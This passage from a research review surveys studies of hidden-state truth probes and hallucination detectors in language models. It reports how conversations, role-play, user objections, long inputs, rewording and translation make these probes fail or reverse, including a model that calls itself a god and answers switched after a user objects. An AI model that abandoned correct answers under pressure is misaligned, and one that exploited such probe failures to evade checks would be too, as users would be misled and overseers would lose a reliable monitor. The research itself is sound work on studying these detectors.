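A classifier trained on these changes reached an AUROC of 0.910 on the questions where Llama-3.1-8B could answer both separate questions, and 0.794 on the full set. Removing a keyword shifted the preference by 0.45 on average for false answers and 0.50 for correct ones. Correct answers therefore depended on strong associations too, and the size of a keyword's effect alone was not enough to identify an error. The method needs many passes through the model and an alternative answer for comparison. On grade-school mathematics problems, where errors can build up over many steps, it scored 0.747, while a hidden-state probe scored 0.806.

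These results limit the claim that models don't represent their own errors. The model encodes information that favours the correct answer, and changing the prompt reveals it, even though standard probes on a single pass mostly fail to detect it.

### Correct answers that the model does not give

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 questions with 62 possible answers, such as countries and languages. Rana calculated a centre for each answer by averaging the last prompt token's hidden states over all questions that received that answer. Late in the network, the hidden state was closest to the centre of the model's own answer in 86% to 94% of test questions. False answers have centres too, so a state close to the centre for "Argentina" indicates that the model will answer "Argentina", not that the answer is correct. Hidden states can also contain traces of a correct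 answer when the model gives a false one.

However, the correct answer often ranked nearly as high. Rana looked at near misses, where a model answered an open question wrongly but chose the right option in multiple choice. At the layer where answers became readable, the correct answer's centre was typically the closest or second closest to the hidden state. For other errors, it typically ranked fourth to eighth. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly found that models can recognise some answers that they fail to produce.

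Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined cases where the first token of the correct answer did not score highest at a model's output. They looked for that token in the middle layers of eight models and counted it as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type.

| Decoding method | Failures with a readable correct token |
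|---|---|
| The model's output layer, applied to earlier layers | 23–42% |
| The same, with a fitted correction for each layer | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

The trained probe clearly beat the random-label control, so some failures contain information about the correct answer. But the three methods often disagreed about which failures did. All three found the correct token in only 10% to 16% of failures.

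Ruscio and Thompson then changed the final hidden state to give the correct token as much support as it typically has in successful answers. The model chose that token in 83% to 92% of failures after the edit, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of cases. Random changes of the same size produced the correct token in at most 0.6% of failures. The edit worked less often on failures with a readable correct token than on similar failures without one, although the difference was clear in only five of the eight models. So whether the correct token is readable is a poor guide to how close the model came to answering correctly.

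These experiments show that the correct answer can leave a trace, which is different from a signal that the chosen answer is wrong. Rana's ranking and Ruscio and Thompson's edit both require the researcher to supply the correct answer. If "Honolulu" and "Chicago" are both readable, a detector still has to identify the correct one. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating readability as belief. The logic test by Villuri and colleagues provides better evidence of a truth signal, because one threshold corrected many of the model's verdicts without anyone supplying the answer to each question.

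### Certainty and knowledge

An associated hallucination might occur because the model never learned the correct answer, or because it learned the answer but failed to use it. Cheang and colleagues do not separate these cases. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate them in *HACK* by asking a model each question six times. They count the model as knowing the answer if all six responses are correct, and as not knowing it if none is. They then use differently worded prompts to repeat the questions that the model answered correctly all six times.

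The models gave false answers to 4% to 14% of these questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when prompted to be truthful and accurate. To check the classification, the researchers shifted hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors where the model had the knowledge and 5% to 7% of those where it seemed to lack it. Since the shift corrected some errors in the second group, six failures don't prove that a model lacks a fact.

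The models were also highly certain in 9% to 43% of their errors despite knowledge, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. When the researchers tested existing methods for preventing such answers, those based on certainty did much worse on these high-certainty errors than on hallucinations in general, while linear probes on hidden states did only slightly worse.

This is evidence that hidden states contain information about errors beyond the model's certainty. It doesn't contradict the results on associated hallucinations, because Simhi and colleagues included only questions that the model could answer under another prompt. A probe might detect a conflict between the correct answer and the false one, or it might just pick out questions on which the model's answers change easily. A model that has learned to associate Obama with Chicago but has never learned his birthplace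 has no correct answer to conflict with "Chicago".

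## How preceding text changes the signal

A hidden state depends on all the text before it, so a probe can give the same answer different scores in different contexts. Some of these differences are necessary. If a retrieved passage gives a drug's dose as 5 mg, the answer "50 mg" should score as less reliable than it would after a passage that gives 50 mg.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for questions that come with a passage. The detector uses three directions in hidden-state space, representing reliance on the passage instead of memory, extraction of relevant information from it, and honesty in answering. With the same amount of labelled data, it did better than SAPLMA and transferred better to new datasets.

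Unrelated text can also move the score. Consider a linear probe that gives true answers higher scores than false ones, with a threshold at 0. If earlier text changes the hidden state from h to h + δ, the score becomes

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

Suppose a correct answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1. If an unrelated paragraph before the question adds 4 to both, they become 6 and 3. The correct answer still scores higher, but the wrong one now passes the threshold. It also scores higher than the correct answer did without the paragraph. The AUROC is 1 with or without the paragraph, but 0.75 when all four scores are pooled. If the paragraph shifts the two scores by different amounts, it can reverse their order, which changing the threshold can't fix.

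### Relevant and irrelevant premises

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests how probes respond to premises. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. The probe then estimates the probability that a given answer is correct.

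A logistic-regression probe on Llama-2-7B was trained without any premises. Even so, its average probability rose from 0.50 with no premises to 0.78 when the premises supported the answer, and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it.

The researchers then replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated statements, and divided the size of the resulting change in probability by the size of the change the real premises had caused. The average ratio was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated statements, so irrelevant text typically changed the probability about as much as relevant text did. These ratios don't show direction, so irrelevant text may raise the probability for some answers and lower it for others. That would affect a decision about one answer much more than it would affect an average. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced the ratios to 0.52 and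 0.58.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted Llama-2-13B's hidden states for the premises towards "false" along the probes' directions. This lowered the probability of answers that followed from those premises by up to about ten percentage points, so the directions seem to play some part in how the model combines a premise with a conclusion. In OLMo-7B, another open model, instruction tuning made the later layers more sensitive to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. The researchers suggest that tuned models are more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with the model's own evaluation.

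### The angle and length of a truth vector

A score along one fixed direction shows only part of what context does to a hidden state. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the change in all dimensions. For each statement, they instructed a model to write a completion that supports it and another that refutes it. One of the two is true and the other false. The truth vector at a given layer is

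v = a_true − a_false

where a_true and a_false are the hidden states at the last token of the two prompts, just before the model starts writing. With v₀ for the truth vector without a passage and v_c for the one with a passage, the two measures are

cos θ = v_c·v₀ / (‖v_c‖ ‖v₀‖) and r = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v₀‖²

For example, if v₀ = (2, 0) and v_c = (2, 2), the angle θ is 45° and the squared-length ratio r is 2. The passage has moved the true and false completions farther apart, but the distance between them along the first dimension is unchanged. A higher r therefore doesn't necessarily help an existing probe, since the probe may use only that dimension.

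In all four models, the angle was close to 90° in the early layers, which is typical of unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions, and then fell to a minimum above zero. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, it began to fall around layer 9 and reached its minimum near layer 15. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and reached its minimum between layers 20 and 25. After the minimum it mostly levelled off, but in three of the models it rose again for political claims and for passages that contradicted what the model had presumably learned.

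Adarsh and colleagues compared the real passages with five kinds of irrelevant text: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, paragraphs from Wikipedia and passages that belonged to other statements. The table shows results from the final layer. "Extra angle" is the angle with the real passage minus the angle with irrelevant text, given as a range across the five kinds.

| Model | r across eight datasets | Extra angle, contradictory passages | Extra angle, agreeing passages |
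|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.01 to 1.34 | 13° to 22° | −10° to 2° |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.85 to 1.18 | 12° to 17° | 0° to 5° |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.98 to 1.13 | −1° to 9° | −9° to −1° |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.95 to 1.26 | 2° to 5° | −3° to 2° |

Passages produced a statistically significant increase in the truth vector's length on seven of eight datasets for Llama, five each for Qwen and SmolLM, and only three for Mistral. Contradictory passages changed the vector's direction more than agreeing ones did. However, the contradictory passages came from a dataset built for larger models, so they may not always have conflicted with what these four models had learned.

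In Llama and Mistral, relevant passages generally turned the vector further than irrelevant text did. For political claims, the difference in Llama was 12° to 14°. In the two smaller models, relevance mainly affected the vector's length. In SmolLM, r was higher with the real passage in 39 of 40 comparisons. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that smaller models have too few dimensions to give different contexts separate directions. But the four models each come from a different family, so differences in training could also explain the result. Legal documents about lobbying were an exception to the pattern in the larger models, with random words turning Llama's vector 11° more than the real company descriptions did.

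Neither measure depends on which completion is true, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" reverses both v₀ and v_c and leaves θ and r unchanged. The measures therefore describe how a passage changes the difference between instructions to support a statement and to refute it. The link to truth comes from separate tests that use labels. Linear probes trained across many statements could separate true completions from false ones, usually best in the middle layers. With a passage in the prompt, shifting hidden states along the average truth vector switched every tested answer in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, and between 11% and 100% of answers in Qwen, depending on the dataset.

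The results also cover only statements for which the model followed all four instructions. When the prompt included ConflictQA passages, Llama followed all four only 41% to 51% of the time.

Adarsh and colleagues propose using an unusually large angle in late layers as a warning that a retrieved passage conflicts with the model's memory. A retrieval system could compute the angle for a new statement because the calculation needs no truth labels. But the angle wouldn't show whether the passage or the memory was wrong, and it correlated only weakly with changes in the model's output probabilities.

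### Conversations that reverse the scores

A probe's ranking would reverse if the angle between its direction and the truth vector exceeded 90°. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

They wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers. They gave the model each question once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and saved the hidden state at the answer token. They then trained a logistic-regression probe on these states to tell factual answers from false ones. If one answer were correct more often, the probe could succeed by relying on the word alone.

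The margin compares the probe's raw scores φ for the factual answer a⁺ and the false answer a⁻, summed over all questions q:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

If the factual answer scores 2 and the false one −1.5, the question adds 3.5 to the margin. If earlier text changes the scores to −0.5 and 1, the question adds −1.5, and the probe now ranks the false answer higher. Because φ is linear, each question's term equals w·v, where v is the difference between the two answers' hidden states. The constant b cancels, so a shift that affects both answers equally does not change the margin.

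The first test was a short conversation in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of each real answer. Two example exchanges follow, one with the answer that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After these three exchanges, the probe scored false answers to new science questions higher than factual ones. The scores from a probe for ethical answers reversed too, and both reversals also occurred in Qwen3-14B.

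One explanation is that the probe had learned which answer is appropriate in the conversation. In ordinary conversations, that is usually the factual answer, so the training data could not distinguish appropriate answers from factual ones. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day conversation, always labelling answers by the facts. To fit these labels, the probe had to use a direction that the instruction doesn't reverse.

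They tested the new probe with two longer conversations. In one, which had already appeared in a 2024 paper, a user and a language model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but processed both as if the model's replies were its own. By the end of each conversation, the margin for questions on its topic had turned negative, while the margin for general facts stayed positive and roughly stable. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

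| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying for error detection. After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question on the topic wrong, and the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe failed where users most needed it, and checking it on general facts would not have revealed the problem.

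The consciousness result is harder to interpret because the correct answers are disputed. The researchers count the model's denials of subjective experience as factual. In that conversation, the scores of all answers also moved somewhat towards "false". This shift cancels out in the margin, but it would make a detector with a fixed threshold flag more true answers.

The reversal also appeared when the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, so it did not depend on replaying another model's words. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. This could be an effect of size, or the smallest model may make less use of a long conversation.

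Finding the direction without labels did not solve the problem. Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction along which opposite answers to the same question get probabilities that add up to 1. Without earlier text, 70 of 100 runs classified at least 90% of general facts correctly. After the conversations, many of these runs did worse than chance, even on general facts.

### Role-playing as an explanation

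Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to the model playing a role, rather than to a lasting change in what it has learned. Their best evidence comes from a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. As Gemma processed the two sides in turn, the margin for questions about consciousness switched back and forth. In another test, they added to the chakras conversation an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras moved much of the way back but remained negative.

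Stories changed the scores much less than conversations did. After Gemma processed a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its scores for questions on the topic hardly changed. A story about a language model gaining consciousness changed them more. This fits the role-playing account, since a model can write a story without speaking as one of its characters. But the stories and conversations also differed in content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of presenting something as fiction.

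*The Assistant Axis* (2026) followed three models through long conversations and measured how far their activations moved from those of the usual assistant role. The activations moved away most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in those about coding. If truth probes depend on the model's role, their errors may be concentrated in certain kinds of conversation.

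A simpler explanation is that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that learns this pattern should give falsehoods a higher probability after a false statement. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that two false sentences before a statement lowered the probability of its correct ending. Changing the hidden states along the directions that separate true from false statements raised it again. The paper demonstrates the full mechanism only in a small artificial model and says large models probably don't use the same one. This pattern alone also wouldn't explain why Gemma's scores for general facts stayed stable while those for chakras reversed, unless the model tracks reliability separately for each topic.

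Other experiments found much smaller effects of role-playing. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They probed false statements the figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". A prompt describing the figure changed what the model said, but had little effect on how true the probe rated these statements. Even fine-tuning on 300 answers in character moved the statements' scores only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. The role did have some effect, since for all 15 figures the prompt lowered scores less for false statements the figure would have believed than for other false statements.

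Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, while Lampinen's team probed the model's own answers. This probably doesn't explain why their results differ, because moving the statements into the model's reply barely changed the results. A prompt that assigns a role may have less effect than several exchanges in which the model has already defended a claim. The two studies also used different models and topics, so we can't tell from them which of these differences matters.

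von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on false answers that three models wrote while playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and similar characters. The dataset contains 8,916 answers. If every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with the usual assistant prompt, a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. Many of the probes failed, especially in this version.

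To find out why, they built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples with wrong answers make another wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't ask the model to express that belief.
- **Following instructions.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, while the wrong answer, "[11]", has the right ones.

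Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. But a new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers in conflict with the instructions, passed all three and separated true from false answers better than the others. Some failures under role-playing therefore come from the choice of training data, and better data can reduce them. One control may not be enough, though, since Lampinen's probe was trained to withstand reversed answers and still failed after the conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions with a character prompt, so it is unclear whether their probe would still work over many turns.

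### When a user objects

A conversation doesn't have to involve unusual roles to weaken a probe. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B questions from TriviaQA and then sent a second message claiming that the answer was wrong and suggesting a plausible false alternative. This lowered the model's accuracy from 59% to 44%. A linear probe, trained only on first answers to other questions, scored the answers before and after the objection. Tran also measured three other signals on the same 195 questions:

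| Signal | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probability of "true" when asked to judge the answer | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The probe and the token probabilities became much less informative, but the model's judgement of its own answer did not. So the model still contained information that could separate right answers from wrong ones, even though the probe trained on first answers no longer extracted it well.

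Tran suggests that the probe tracks which answer the model keeps rather than whether that answer is true. When the second message only asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, the probe's estimated probability of correctness rose by 0.32 on answers that stayed wrong. For Llama-3-8B, it rose by 0.20. But it barely rose for Qwen2-7B and fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4, so the pattern is not a general property of hidden states. Wrong answers also start with low scores, so a probe that becomes less accurate in a new context could move them closer to the average without tracking whether the model keeps its answer.

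### Longer inputs

Retrieved documents can be much longer than the examples used to build a detector. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests how length affects kNNGuard, a detector that compares each new input with 50 supported and 50 hallucinated answers, each stored with its passage and question. kNNGuard finds the 13 stored examples whose last-token hidden states are most similar to the input's, and closer examples count more towards the score. It repeats this at nine layers and gives more weight to layers that separate the two groups well.

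A second version uses one sentence embedding for the passage, question and answer together. Ronchetti tested both on HaluBench, with a bank of inputs no longer than 256 tokens. The AUROCs were:

| Vectors compared | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 |
| Hidden states, Gemma-4-E4B | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 |
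| Sentence embeddings, MiniLM | 0.513–0.523 | 0.538 on average | 0.460–0.499 |

The sentence embeddings stayed near chance even when the whole input fitted into the encoder, so joint encoding was not enough. However, the comparison favored the hidden states, which came from models with billions of parameters and followed a prompt asking the model to classify the input. The much smaller MiniLM had no such prompt. A whole-text embedding also mostly reflects the passage, so the nearest examples are probably about similar topics, whether or not their answers are supported. A classifier trained on the embeddings might find information that comparing nearest examples misses.

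Ronchetti attributes the decline on longer inputs to three problems. The first is a shift in the hidden states. The detector scales each new vector using the average and spread of the short examples, which may not suit longer inputs. For supported answers in Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine similarity between the average vectors of these examples and the test inputs was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones. Gemma's values were 0.910, 0.063 and 0.248. In both models, the medium inputs were less similar to the short examples than the long inputs were, which suggests that length is not the only cause of the shift.

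Truncation affects only the sentence embeddings. MiniLM discards everything after the first 256 tokens, and the passage comes before the question and answer. The question therefore begins after the cut-off in 61% to 66% of medium inputs and in all long inputs, so MiniLM never processes the answer in a long input.

The third proposed problem is dilution. The last token's hidden state has to represent thousands of tokens, so a contradiction with one sentence in the passage may change it only slightly.

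Ronchetti tried several repairs that don't require training. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the two test runs:

| Setup | Hidden states, medium inputs | Hidden states, long inputs | Embeddings, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank | 0.710 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
| One bank with short and long examples | 0.853 | 0.570 | 0.476 |
| Separate short and long banks | 0.649 | 0.607 | 0.489 |
| Separate banks, encoder for long texts | 0.649 | 0.607 | 0.477 |
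| The same, scored in 256-token windows | 0.632 | 0.562 | 0.467 |

Adding longer examples to the bank greatly improved results on medium inputs, but no fix worked well on long ones. Using a separate bank for inputs over 256 tokens made results on medium inputs worse. Ronchetti notes that the long bank contained only examples of more than 512 tokens, so neither bank had examples close in length to some medium inputs.

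Removing truncation did not help the sentence embeddings. The new encoder accepts up to 32,768 tokens, more than enough for every input, but its AUROC on long inputs was 0.477. Truncation would have prevented MiniLM from working on long inputs, but it can't be the only reason the embeddings failed.

Scoring the input in windows was meant to reduce dilution. For hidden states, the method scored the state at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores. This lowered the AUROC on long inputs from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer comes last, so the causal mask prevents the earlier hidden states from containing any information about it. On a separate test for harmful content, where any part of the text can be harmful by itself, windows raised the AUROC on long inputs from 0.722 to 0.828.

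Averaging over only the answer's tokens, as Rathmayr and colleagues did, would avoid adding these uninformative states. They trained their probe on many more labelled examples than kNNGuard stores, so it is unclear how much of its better performance comes from pooling. Dilution remains a plausible explanation for the weak results on long inputs, but so does the small number of examples in the bank, and Ronchetti's experiments do not separate the two.

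### Length or HaluEval?

The near-perfect result on short inputs may be due more to HaluEval than to the inputs' length. All 100 examples in the short bank come from HaluEval, and Volodichev and colleagues found that counting words is almost enough to separate its false answers from its true ones. The long bank comes from two other collections, PubMedQA and RAGTruth. Ronchetti does not report how many inputs in each test group come from each source, but HaluEval probably makes up most of the short group because it has 10,000 answers.

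If so, the fall from 0.99 to between 0.51 and 0.60 reflects two changes. The inputs get longer, and more of the errors come from datasets where the short bank's clues no longer apply. The second change could also explain why the medium inputs were less similar to the short bank than the long ones were. It may account for part of the improvement with the mixed bank too, since that bank added examples from new sources as well as longer ones.

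The harmful-content test is a partial check, because all its inputs come from one dataset. With a short bank, the hidden-state AUROC still fell, from 0.777 to 0.587 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.706 to 0.521 for Gemma-4-E4B. Length therefore probably weakens the detector, but the drop was less than half as large as on HaluBench. Adding unrelated text to the short HaluEval passages, without changing the questions or answers, would show how much of the decline comes from length alone.

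## Changes of wording, language and dataset

A detector trained on "Canberra is the capital of Australia" may later have to judge "The capital of Australia, Canberra is", the same claim in Hindi, or a claim about a court case. These tests change different things, though researchers often call them all tests of generalisation. Rewording changes the text but keeps the fact and the task. Translation also changes the vocabulary, and a model may be much less accurate in the new language. A new dataset can change the subject, the form of the answers, the typical errors and the labelling rule at once.

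A random split of one benchmark does not test changes of wording, language or dataset. The test questions are new, but they share the language, answer format and labelling rule of the training questions, so any clue that predicts the training labels will also predict the test labels. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval for a score based only on word overlap between hallucinated and reference answers. Keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split stops a probe from memorising questions, but does not remove such clues.

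### The same fact in other words

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) alters true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset of simple statements, TruthfulQA, and the multiple-choice datasets MMLU and OpenBookQA. The changes include adding typos and stray punctuation, reordering clauses in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), negating the statements, and translating them into French and Spanish. Negating a statement reverses its true/false label, while the other changes are meant to preserve it.

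To measure how unusual each version was, they used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If a typo lowers one of those probabilities to 0.005, the perplexity rises to 6.3.

The researchers tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They tried to tell true statements from false ones with a linear probe, a small neural network, and a prompt asking the model whether the statement is true. On Azaria and Mitchell's unchanged statements, all three methods had AUROCs of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. Typos, punctuation changes and Yoda-style word order raised the perplexity, and the AUROC fell roughly in proportion. Translation lowered the AUROC more sharply without measurably raising the perplexity, so perplexity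 can't explain every drop in AUROC.

Haller and colleagues summarise the decline as the slope of AUROC against perplexity. For Llama-3.1-8B on the simple statements, the slope was −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.64 for the prompt. With the neural network, it ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the largest model was the least robust. The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size, because the slopes are hard to convert into lost AUROC. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a slope between two fully standardised variables can't be below −1. They also report both −1.76 and −0.53 for the same model and type of probe on MMLU.

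On MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in their original form, the AUROC started higher but fell about as steeply. It was fairly robust for sociology and marketing but fell quickly for school-level world history, which has longer questions.

### Did the representation fail, or only the probe?

A probe can fail on reworded text because the rewording changes how hidden states differ between true and false statements, or because it removes the difference. Suppose true statements have the hidden state (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and a probe uses the first number as its score. If rewording moves these states to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the probe scores every statement 0 and its AUROC falls to 0.5. A new probe trained on the reworded statements would use the second number and reach an AUROC of 1. But if rewording moves every state to (0, 0), a new probe would fail too.

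Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the altered text, so their results point to the second kind of failure, in which the information becomes harder to extract even for a probe fitted to the new wording. Negation, by contrast, seems to leave the information intact. Classifiers trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, as described earlier, but the neural network did about as well when trained on negated statements as it did on the originals. The representation still separated true from false, and the failure was limited to the classifiers that had not been trained on negated statements.

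Refitting the probes can't show that the model has lost the fact, because they used only the last token's hidden state and the information might have remained at other tokens. Some alterations may also have damaged the statements. A typo in a name can make it unclear whom a statement is about, and automatic translation and negation sometimes change the meaning. Careful paraphrases would be a fairer test of everyday variation, but Haller and colleagues note that such paraphrases are hard to produce automatically.

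*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests paraphrases in five models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. A linear "honesty direction" fitted on the original TruthfulQA questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original wording. On paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, whether the paraphrase replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or came from translating the question into another language and back. The test didn't refit the direction on the paraphrases, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of failure. The near-perfect starting score also suggests that fine-tuning had created an unusually easy clue, which ordinary errors may lack.

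### Hindi mixed with English

Many Hindi speakers type in Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) created artificial Hinglish from 2,242 Hindi questions with passages by replacing up to about 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones, while keeping the Hindi grammar. Three models answered the mixed questions, the Hindi originals and 1,190 English questions. An answer counted as faithful if its word-overlap F1 with the reference was at least 0.5.

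Singh trained linear probes on the last prompt token, before the answer, and on the last answer token. Each cell gives the two AUROCs in that order:

| Training → test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 0.769 / 0.811 | 0.755 / 0.894 | 0.771 / 0.837 |
| English → Hinglish | 0.898 / 0.924 | 0.917 / 0.939 | 0.876 / 0.934 |
| Hindi → Hinglish | 0.953 / 0.963 | 0.939 / 0.991 | 0.943 / 0.964 |
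| Hinglish → Hinglish | 0.932 / 0.949 | 0.893 / 0.977 | 0.962 / 0.981 |

Probes trained on Hindi did about as well on Hinglish as probes trained on Hinglish, and probes trained on English were usually only slightly worse. Singh concludes that the signal persists when languages are mixed.

However, the English-trained probes scored higher on Hinglish than on English in all six comparisons. A change of language should make the test harder, so the Hinglish labels were probably easier to predict for some other reason, possibly the labelling rule. Qwen's share of answers labelled faithful fell from 81.5% in English to 3.3% in Hindi and 5.9% in Hinglish, and Mistral had only 17 answers labelled faithful for the 2,242 Hindi questions. The prompt did not specify an answer language. A correct English answer shares no words with a Hindi reference, so the rule would label it hallucinated, and a probe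 could score well by detecting which language the model was about to use.

The Hinglish questions are also altered copies of the Hindi training questions, and the English set covers some of the same facts, so the study is closer to a test of rewording than a test of new facts in a new language. Keeping all versions of a fact together in either the training set or the test set would remove this overlap. Natural Hinglish, which Singh could not obtain, would make the test more realistic.

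### English and Arabic

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested transfer in both directions between English and Arabic. It used 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in a hand-checked Arabic translation, plus HalluScore, a separate Arabic set of 827 that includes questions on Arab culture, religion and mathematics. Six models wrote their own answers in each language, and GPT-4o labelled them. GPT-4o agreed with a bilingual annotator on 91% of 180 answers.

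The detector did not use the hidden states directly. It measured how much the hidden states and attention weights changed between layers, added statistics on token probabilities, and passed all of these to a small neural network. The AUROCs were:

| Training → test | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA → same | 0.72 | 0.67–0.83 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA → same | 0.75 | 0.65–0.79 |
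| HalluScore → same | 0.68 | 0.57–0.80 |
| English → Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.63 | 0.43–0.78 |
| Arabic → English TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.44–0.66 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA → HalluScore | 0.70 | 0.55–0.86 |
| HalluScore → Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.68 | 0.44–0.74 |
| English TruthfulQA → HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |
| HalluScore → English TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.51–0.65 |

Changing the language lowered detection scores more on average than changing the dataset within Arabic, but the effect varied widely between models. A detector trained on Phi-4-mini's English answers scored 0.78 on the model's Arabic answers, as high as a detector trained on Arabic. For SILMA-9B, a model optimised for Arabic, detectors trained on one language and tested on the other scored 0.43 to 0.44 in both directions, so they ranked hallucinated answers as slightly safer than reliable ones. Alansari and colleagues suggest that balanced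 multilingual training gives a model more similar representations across languages. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size and design.

Translating the questions preserves their topics and trick premises, so a detector could still transfer by recognising which questions are hard. Recognising the answers is less of a concern, because each model wrote new ones in Arabic.

### French, Bangla and Amharic

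Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, translated the answers as well, keeping the English labels. Their detector summarises the hidden states at up to 32 layers with statistics such as size and spread, then combines several classifiers. The AUROCs for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, in that order, were:

| Test language | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 / 0.985 | 0.983 / 0.982 |
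| French | 0.962 / 0.958 | 0.955 / 0.949 |
| Bangla | 0.891 / 0.884 | 0.876 / 0.863 |
| Amharic | 0.785 / 0.762 | 0.758 / 0.734 |

The English scores come from five-fold cross-validation within each dataset. For the other languages, the paper reports no "language-specific fine-tuning" but is unclear about whether the classifiers were trained on English answers or translated ones. If they were trained on translated answers, the scores show that a detector can work in Amharic but don't show that it can transfer from English.

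The translations probably carry over clues from the originals. A long answer in English will usually be long in French too, so the length difference in HaluEval's question-answering set would survive. In the TriviaQA test, the correct answers come from the dataset and the false ones from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. A classifier could learn to tell these two sources apart, perhaps even after translation. Alvi and colleagues attribute the decline in Bangla and Amharic to the models' weaker command of those languages, but translation may also have blurred some of the clues. Running a word-count baseline in each language would show how much of the score depends on length, and asking the models to write their own Amharic answers would avoid the problem.

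### New datasets and new tasks

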